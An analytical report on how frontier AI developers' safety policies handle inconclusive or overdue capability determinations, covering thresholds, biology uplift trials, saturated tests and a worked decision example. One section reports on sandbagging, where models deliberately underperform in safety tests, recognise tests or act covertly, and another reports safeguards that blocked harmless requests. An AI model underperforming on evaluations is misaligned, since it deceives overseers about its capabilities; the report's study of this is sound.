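# How frontier AI developers' safety policies handle inconclusive or overdue risk decisions

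## What the policies are and where a decision can stall

A frontier safety policy is a set of rules that an AI developer publishes about its own most capable ("frontier") models. If a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability, the rules require the developer to put matching safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has adopted a similar one. The policies address severe dangers, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or one that could break into well-defended computer systems on its own.

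Such a policy needs a capability threshold, which is a described level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. It also needs tests that show where a model stands, the safeguards themselves, and a person or body with the authority to decide. A *determination* is the formal decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are good enough. Developers do not always make determinations on time and on clear evidence, and when they don't, what the policy provides for in the meantime matters a great deal.

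### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

Biology shows most clearly how the parts work together. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it can give "novice" actors, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance to indicate that the model may have reached the threshold. It can then order slower and more expensive "deep dives", which include wet lab studies, where people handle real biological materials, and attempts by experts to draw the dangerous ability out of the model.

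OpenAI cannot release a High model to users until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers abilities that would open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI uses the same two thresholds for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research.

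Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of that kind. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage. The fourth covers systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, with a current focus on AI research. Anthropic's safeguards for the first threshold include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), special access for trusted users, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained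 model).

At Anthropic, "required" now has a looser meaning than this outline suggests. Since February 2026 the company has kept two lists, one of safeguards it plans to implement whatever its competitors do and one of more ambitious safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. It does not commit to following the industry list on its own. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

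### Where the policies came from

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with proposing such policies. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later described the principle as "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model passes a certain level of ability, a stricter set of safeguards applies. This let the company make promises about dangers that did not exist yet. The policy sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, which Anthropic hoped to fill in once it had a better idea of what more capable models would be like. Anthropic also hoped that the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards before a launch, and that rival companies would copy it.

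According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months. In its first framework, published on 18 December 2023, OpenAI (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It graded each model before and after safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. Governments have since begun to require developers to publish frameworks of this general kind.

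The policies keep changing, so it matters which version applied when a decision was made. Anthropic has issued nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its 2023 policy in April 2025, dropping the low and medium grades and moving persuasion out of the framework. It was still applying the April 2025 version on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated its Astra model as the company's first at the Critical level. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that a replacement was on the way.

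### Who decides

At Anthropic, the decision rests with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy day to day. The company's specialists draft a Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or deploying models. They pass the report to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after making that decision. The Trust is a separate oversight body that can, among other things, ask for an outside review of a Risk Report.

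The one exception is when a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that its model adds little to the danger already coming from other companies' models. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. Anthropic also has the Responsible Scaling Officer make "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so one of the two people who approve a decision also settles what the rules mean. The policy has no tie-break for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

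At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reads the test results and a separate report on safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. But the chief executive also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, or delegates that job. OpenAI states that leadership may decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so a missing recommendation does not block a release.

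The 2023 framework made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for producing the evidence. The team ran the tests and sent a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Three ways a decision stalls

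A determination is *inconclusive* when the tests neither show that the model crossed the threshold nor rule it out. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous.

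A decision can also stall when everyone agrees about the model but the safeguards are not ready. The developer may not have finished building them, or may not know what would be enough. When OpenAI wrote its 2025 framework, it had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the framework requires further development to stop until OpenAI has specified them. Anthropic has pointed to a harder problem. In a report, the research institute RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable state attackers from stealing a model, and judges that level "currently not possible". A developer that required this security before going ahead could be left waiting for something no company can build alone.

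The third kind of stall is administrative: an assessment is late, or nobody has signed it. This can happen whether the science is clear or nobody has looked at it. Anthropic (2026), on its running page of policy updates, acknowledges a small example from 2024, when it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month interval in its policy had run out. It explained that the extra days made for better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The episode shows that a determination can be *overdue* only if the policy sets a date or an event by which somebody must act, so a decision with no such deadline can remain unmade for a long time without counting as late.

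Uncertainty about a model's abilities can lead a developer to run a longer study, which can delay the risk assessment. Anthropic found that by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were already available.

### What happens by default

A policy's *default* is what happens while no determination has been made. The policy can treat the model as dangerous, keep its existing classification, or refer the question to a named person.

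Suppose a developer has built a model called Heron. The previous model fell below the biology threshold and was released with ordinary safeguards. Heron does better than expected on the quick tests, so the developer can't use those results to rule out that it crosses the threshold. But the tests also can't show whether an amateur using Heron would succeed in a real laboratory. A proper trial would take four months, and the release is three weeks away.

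Under *precautionary classification*, a rule that treats unresolved models as dangerous, Heron counts as having crossed the threshold from today. If the stronger safeguards already exist, the developer can still release Heron in three weeks with its biology answers screened, though it will refuse some biologists' legitimate requests. If the trial later clears the model, those safeguards will have been unnecessary. If the safeguards do not exist, the developer cannot release Heron, and the missing safeguards stall the release instead of the unresolved risk decision.

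Now suppose the existing classification stands until somebody proves otherwise. Heron takes over its predecessor's status and comes out on schedule with ordinary safeguards. If the trial then goes badly, people will have been using an under-protected model for about three months. The developer can add screening at that point, but it cannot get back weights that a thief has copied in the meantime. (The same rule would be protective if the earlier model had already been above the threshold, because Heron would then start with the stronger safeguards.)

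Leaving the decision to a named officer makes the outcome harder to predict. The officer might let a few vetted laboratories use Heron, hold the release for a month to see partial results, or go ahead as planned. That flexibility is useful when the rules fit the facts badly, but it also leaves one person to decide whether an uncertain danger should delay a launch. OpenAI had a similar worry in 2023, when it planned safety drills at least once a year to practise "default" responses to emergencies and to test them against "the pressures of our business or our culture". The 2025 framework gave the drills a lower priority, in favour of continuous testing of safeguards. If the officer doesn't decide, the policy still needs one of the other two defaults as a fallback.

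Developers might accept precaution in some cases and resist it in others partly because its cost depends on whether the necessary safeguards exist. Suppose that stronger safeguards would cost the developer 1 unit, that releasing a dangerous Heron without them would do 100 units of harm, and that they would prevent all of it. Precaution is then worthwhile whenever the chance that Heron is dangerous exceeds 1 in 100. But if the safeguards don't exist, precaution means not releasing Heron at all. If that would cost the developer 30 units, the chance has to exceed 30 in 100. These numbers are made up, and real harms are much harder to quantify, but precaution is harder to justify without available safeguards. Anthropic says that it took the precautionary approach when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and that it managed the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. It also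 warns that this may not hold at higher levels.

A developer can also combine approaches. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that it was getting harder to be confident of this. It kept the lower classification and still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

A policy can be very strict about a finding of danger yet have no default for when there is no finding. OpenAI's framework has a strict halt clause for Critical models, but when its advisory group wants more evidence before making a recommendation, the framework provides for further research with no deadline and no interim status for the model. Anthropic's October 2024 policy instead required the company to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, so without a finding the company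 had not yet met its own requirements.

Some of Anthropic's current duties begin only when it makes a finding. For example, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses risks of sabotage or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. The 30-day period does not start until Anthropic makes that determination.

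## Why capability tests often fail to settle the question

Most tests of dangerous capabilities can show that a model is below a threshold, but few can show that it is above one. Anthropic calls these *rule-out* and *rule-in* tests in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model). A low score on a rule-out test is good evidence that the model is below the threshold, and a high score on a rule-in test is good evidence that the model has crossed it. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually involve trials with people.

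### What a high score leaves open

A rule-out test measures something necessary but not sufficient for doing harm, such as the knowledge of virology needed to make a virus. A model that gets virology questions wrong probably can't guide an amateur through the work. Getting them right is much weaker evidence that it can, because the amateur would still have to obtain materials, keep cells alive and notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

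OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that passing a capability test "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". These tests are therefore most useful while models are too weak to pass them. A model that passes is in what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity".

Some tests are designed with a range of inconclusive scores. Anthropic gave Opus 4 two long virology tasks covering both virus design and the laboratory steps for making the virus. It treated a score below 50% as ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold, a score above 80% as evidence that it had, and a score in between as requiring more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 55% and 64%, both in the inconclusive range, and Anthropic relied on other evidence to conclude that it was below the threshold.

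### Saturated tests and missing pass marks

A test is *saturated* when models do so well that the score no longer separates worrying models from the rest. The Virology Capabilities Test asks multiple-choice questions about text and images, and human experts average 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten that average, so Anthropic considered the test saturated by May 2025. Anthropic was still using it in September 2026, when the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a score of 58%. From this and its other automated tests, Anthropic concluded only that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the lower biology threshold, which covers helping people with basic technical training.

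Small differences in these scores mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the virology test, two older models swapped places, although neither model had changed. Mythos 5's score rose from 56% to 59%, and Opus 5's fell from 59% to 55%.

Harder tests also have problems. In one, a model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the screening that DNA manufacturers run on orders. In May 2025, Anthropic set the threshold at success with one pathogen against several screening methods, and no model met it. By September 2026, it required success with all ten pathogens to record even "low concern", and Mythos 5.1 succeeded with one. Anthropic now plans to drop the test because the automatic grading can reject designs that might work and accept designs that wouldn't.

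Results can also conflict. Opus 4 did well on the virology tasks, but it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below the threshold of 27 and slightly worse than its predecessors. Anthropic put little weight on that result because the human grading was unreliable. Experts can disagree too. Of three chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero.

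For some abilities, nobody knows where the pass mark should be. Anthropic had no clear pass mark for a set of "creative biology" questions, so it compared Opus 4's score with Sonnet 3.7's. It warned that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which each model is only a little better than the last and nobody notices when one crosses an important line. It therefore didn't treat the results as strong evidence that Opus 4 was below the higher biology threshold, which at the time concerned help to state weapons programmes.

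That threshold now covers models that could replace world-leading weapons specialists, and it has become harder to apply. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its November 2026 model was also below the threshold. But he wanted to know what result would have put the model above it, and he doubted that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

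### Why a score is a lower bound

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by writing better prompts, giving it software tools or letting it try several times. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because better elicitation may later reveal more capability in the same model.

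How a test is run and scored can make a large difference to the result. On the creative biology questions, Anthropic found that Opus 4 scored 45% on average, but 81% counting only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic considered the average more realistic because an attacker wouldn't know which of the 30 answers was right. That is reasonable for an amateur working alone, but an attacker who could check the answers in a laboratory would do better than the average. Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

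*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the website AI Lab Watch, objects that a lower bound on a model's capabilities can't rule out a danger, because a developer needs to know the most that the model could do. The developer could estimate this by adding a safety buffer to the test score to allow for better elicitation later, but the critique points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework didn't mention one. OpenAI's newer governance framework refers to "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their size.

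Choosing the size of a safety buffer is difficult. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer to allow for further training with more computing power. In 2024 the company acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

### Models that do worse in tests than in use

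A model can also score badly because it refuses to answer. Developers try to avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that make it refuse, but this doesn't always work. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, the helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic believes this made no significant difference to its conclusions. The helpful-only version was also an earlier snapshot, so several of the published scores don't come from the released model.

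Deliberate underperformance would be more serious. OpenAI defines *sandbagging* as a model's ability and tendency to behave significantly differently in safety tests than in real use. It proposes either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. But to set that bound, the developer has to estimate how much ability the model might be hiding. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations of its case that misaligned models pose little risk: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and they may be better at acting covertly than it believes.

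The only useful result of a rule-out test is a low score, which suggests that the model lacks the capability being tested. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, would weaken that evidence.

### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

Even an accurate score doesn't show how much harm a model would make possible. A *human uplift trial* addresses this more directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. These trials were rare in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic.

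In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps. The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4 had multiplied scores by 2.53 and Sonnet 4 by 1.70.

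Anthropic's analysis had indicated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic decided the result was too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

The small size of the groups supports that caution. Anthropic doesn't explain what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations, which describe how much individual participants differed, a rough calculation with nine people in each group gives a plausible range of about 1.8 to 3.6 for the true uplift. If they describe uncertainty about the group averages, the range is wider. Both ranges include values above 2.8.

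However, every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a score of 63% did not mean that a participant was 63% of the way to a weapon. Anthropic considers written plans a much weaker guide to danger than real-world work, which also takes hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It relied on a probabilistic model to estimate real uplift from test results.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

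Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in summer 2025 to complete tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

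The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories commonly use. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is wide enough to be compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half. The result is fairly good evidence that these models didn't triple beginners' success on these tasks, but it can't rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial lost most of its statistical power. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had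 only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

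Participants in the laboratory could use Opus 4, the model that had multiplied planning scores by 2.5 in Anthropic's trial. The two trials measured different things, but the contrast suggests that a model that helps people write a plan may not help them carry it out.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available partway through. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, so more experienced users might have got more help. The trial also did not test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

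Some evidence suggests that newer models help more, at least with planning. In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had five teams, each with a biologist and an AI expert, plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant disease specialists. But all the biologists had doctoral-level training and nobody had to carry out a plan, so the exercise can't replace a new laboratory trial with beginners.

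### Deciding without a clear answer

A developer still has to decide how to treat the model. Heron, the invented model that did well on the quick tests, can serve as an example again, with new invented numbers. Let *p* be the probability that Heron is over the threshold. Let *C* be the loss from putting safeguards on Heron if it doesn't need them, and *L* the loss from releasing it without them if it is dangerous.

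If the developer treats Heron as dangerous, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it treats Heron as safe, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. Treating Heron as dangerous is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

With *C* = 1 and *L* = 50, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. (The earlier calculation for Heron counted the cost of safeguards whether or not they were needed. The two methods give almost the same answer when *L* is much larger than *C*.)

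Suppose the developer initially sees a 20% chance that Heron is dangerous. The developer's test misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like Heron, 200 would be dangerous, and the test would miss 60 of them. The other 800 would be safe, and the test would clear 720. So 780 models would get a clean result, and 60 of those, or about 7.7%, would be dangerous.

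A clean result therefore leaves Heron well above the 2% cut-off. If the test flags Heron, the probability that it is dangerous rises to about 64%. The developer should use the safeguards in either case, so the test doesn't change the decision. A clean result would bring Heron below the cut-off only if the test missed no more than about 7% of dangerous models. Three clean results from separate tests as accurate as the original would also be enough, but only if the tests failed for unrelated reasons. If all three used the same weak prompts, the second and third would add little evidence.

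One objection is that a 2% cut-off would flag nearly every new frontier model, since no developer could be 98% sure of safety on tests like these. Flagging every model would do little to identify which ones deserve the most attention, and the safeguards interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but it continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

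The rule flags many models when *C* is low and the possible harm is large, which is sensible. But if the safeguards aren't ready and delaying Heron raises *C* to 10, the cut-off is about 17%. The same test can then change the decision. A clean result puts the probability at 7.7%, which favours release, while a flag favours delay. The cut-off also depends on how well the safeguards work. If they would prevent only half of the harm, the original cut-off rises from about 2% to about 4%.

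Developers can also reduce the harm caused by a wrong classification. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical research organisations to apply for a version with looser safeguards, so that a precautionary classification doesn't have to shut out every legitimate user.

Nobody can measure *p* or *L* well, so a developer could reach almost any conclusion by adjusting them. Better tests would at least narrow the disagreement over *p*. OpenAI first thought its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, then concluded after more tests that it had. Testers can let a model attack real software in a sealed environment and see whether it gets in. They can't check the last steps of making a biological weapon in the same way, so assessments of biological risk will probably continue to depend on indirect evidence.

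## What the policies say when a capability finding is inconclusive

When tests can't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the safeguards required depend on what the developer has to prove. Some rules require stronger safeguards unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. Others require them only once the model has reached the threshold or the developer has found that it has. When the evidence is unclear, the two approaches can give opposite results. Anthropic took the first, stricter approach until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. OpenAI's rules depend more on a finding that the model has reached the threshold, although the company has sometimes been more cautious than they require. Google DeepMind tries to get a warning before a model reaches the threshold.

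### Anthropic's old rule

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began requiring an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Under versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the policy, from March and May 2025, if Anthropic couldn't make that case, it would by default "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A model under ordinary ASL-2 safeguards would move up to ASL-3, and Anthropic would run a follow-up assessment to check that the model didn't need ASL-4.

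The case had four parts:

- Anthropic had to map the most likely and most serious ways that people could use the model to cause harm, and argue that it hadn't overlooked any that carried substantial risk.
- It needed strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills.
- It had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources couldn't get useful results from a version without safety training, because an attacker might steal the model or get around its safeguards.
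- It had to forecast, informally, how much test results might improve before the next full round of testing.

A serious gap in any of these could undermine the case that the model was safe. A high score on a virology test, for instance, would weaken the evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, even if nobody knew whether a beginner could use its answers. The rule suited rule-out tests because Anthropic only had to find that it could no longer argue convincingly that the model was safe before adding safeguards, rather than prove that the model was dangerous.

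In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic anticipated that there might be a "substantial period" in which its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still couldn't rule out the risk. It said it would then choose to implement the safeguards.

The default's wording had a small gap. In the policy's summary, the default applied whenever Anthropic was unable to make its case, but in the detailed section, it applied when "we determine we are unable" to do so. Under the detailed wording, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have avoided triggering the default by never deciding. That wouldn't have cleared the model for release, because the policy allowed deployment only if a model was sufficiently far below the thresholds, or if it had the stronger safeguards and was sufficiently far below the next set of thresholds. Anthropic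 couldn't have shown that a model met either condition while the question was still open.

A larger limit was that Anthropic needed to make the full case only for models that were "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. That meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic improvements, or six months of accumulated improvements in techniques such as fine-tuning and prompting. Other models needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered a full assessment, which the officer could do at any time.

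The rule also didn't cover cyberattacks. Anthropic listed the ability to carry them out as one that needed investigation but set no threshold for it, so an inconclusive cybersecurity result didn't require new safeguards. Version 3.4 has no cybersecurity threshold either.

Anthropic's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had provided "sufficient" evidence, and the policy gave no probability or other numerical standard for that. Even with a strict burden of proof, weak evidence could be accepted if they were easily satisfied.

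### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

By February 2026, Anthropic had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. It had designed the default for this "zone of ambiguity" and had added the relevant safeguards in such cases.

Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it was disappointed by the effect. It concluded that its internal uncertainty made a weak public case. "We can't rule it out" is a good reason for a company to protect its own model, but it is much less likely to persuade a competitor to take on the same burden.

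That is disappointing, but it is a weak argument against the default, because the evidence would have been equally ambiguous under any other rule. Anthropic's stronger argument was that, at higher levels of capability, some of the safeguards its policy required might be impossible to implement without help from other companies and governments.

The old default made this problem worse because it applied again at each new level. Once Anthropic had moved a model up to ASL-3, it had to use the same procedure to show that the model was sufficiently far below the next thresholds, or treat the model as having crossed those too. Because Anthropic had never fully defined the ASL-4 safeguards, a series of inconclusive tests could have left it needing safeguards that it might not be able to build.

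Anthropic could have avoided this by writing ASL-4 and ASL-5 requirements that were easy to meet, but it rejected that option because easy requirements would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it moved the burden of proof into its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to following on its own. There, it calls on developers to make "a strong argument" that their systems won't significantly increase the risk of catastrophe.

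### Duties that wait for a finding

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no general rule for treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the capability finding is inconclusive. Several of the duties in it begin only when Anthropic "determines" or "concludes" something.

Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic reaches no conclusion, the requirement doesn't apply, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request a review.

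Whether Anthropic must report on a model can also depend on its own findings. It must include a model used only internally in a Risk Report if it has determined that the model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research that significantly exceed those covered before. It must include models that it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research whether or not it has made such a finding. For a newly released model, it must provide a separate risk analysis if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

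Suppose Anthropic's staff disagree about whether an internal model is significantly riskier than its predecessors. The model helps human researchers but doesn't do fully autonomous research. While the disagreement lasts, Anthropic doesn't have to include the model in a Risk Report or publish a separate analysis of it. Under the old policy, failing to show that a new and notably more capable model didn't need stronger safeguards would itself have been a reason to strengthen them.

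Anthropic must, however, publish Risk Reports at regular intervals whether or not it has made a finding. Each report must cover all its publicly released models, discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also review decisions made between reports to use covered models internally. Anthropic therefore can't leave an inconclusive finding about a public model unreported for long, but it can meet this requirement by describing the uncertainty, without adding safeguards.

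The change also makes less difference at the lower biology threshold than it appears to. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that reach this threshold, whatever other companies do. It has used these protections on relevant models since May 2025, so another ambiguous biology result may not change how it protects its models. The old default would have mattered more at the higher thresholds, where the extra safeguards would be new.

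### Thresholds with uncertainty built in

Some of Anthropic's current thresholds can be met without proof. The sabotage threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and for which it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, so an inconclusive test result might be enough to meet it. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic accepts a fairly simple safety argument while the danger is merely plausible, but expects more evidence as the danger becomes harder to rule out.

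Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also allows for prediction. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it "observes or expects" AI progress to double in speed, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

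In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together increase effective scale ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double the speed of progress.

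To apply the test, Anthropic has to compare progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Nobody can directly observe how fast AI would be improving today if researchers weren't using AI. Anthropic has acknowledged that the threshold is difficult to put into practice.

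The words "or expects" mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic announced in an amended financial filing that it had determined the threshold was met (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

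They may have different consequences, though, because the external review requirement depends on Anthropic concluding that a model has crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, a finding about expected future models might not be enough to trigger it. The Responsible Scaling Officer would decide how to interpret the requirement.

Anthropic can also change a threshold while its models are close to it. It revised the automated research threshold in April and July 2026, and the higher biology threshold in May. In July, it clarified that the research threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that the threshold was meant to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration, and a steady trend might continue as it is.

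That is a sensible distinction, and a clearer threshold should lead to fewer inconclusive findings. But changing a threshold can also replace an inconvenient finding with one that suits the developer. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes a record of them. It also listed the changes to both thresholds in its August 2026 Risk Report, so outsiders can at least see when a threshold has changed.

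### OpenAI's three options

OpenAI's process starts when a planned deployment has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold and no existing safeguards report covers the risks. OpenAI runs its automated tests and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group's options include deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold and asking for deep dives to gather more evidence.

The group may decide that a model is below the threshold if its automated test scores stayed under the levels set in advance. High scores don't automatically put a model above the threshold, because the group also considers how reliable the tests were and any other evidence. A model with high scores and mixed evidence is therefore a natural candidate for a deep dive. A deep dive has no deadline, and the model has no interim status while it is under way.

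Under a separate rule, OpenAI will start preparing safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination. This helps because a late start could leave the company with a dangerous model and no safeguards for it. But "likely" is a higher bar than "we can't rule it out". Heron, the invented model from earlier, initially had a 20% chance of being dangerous, which most people wouldn't call likely. Even when the rule does apply, the safeguards may not be ready by launch.

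A plausible chance of crossing a threshold is enough to require tests, and a likely crossing is enough to start work on safeguards. Finished safeguards are required before release only if the model reaches the High threshold.

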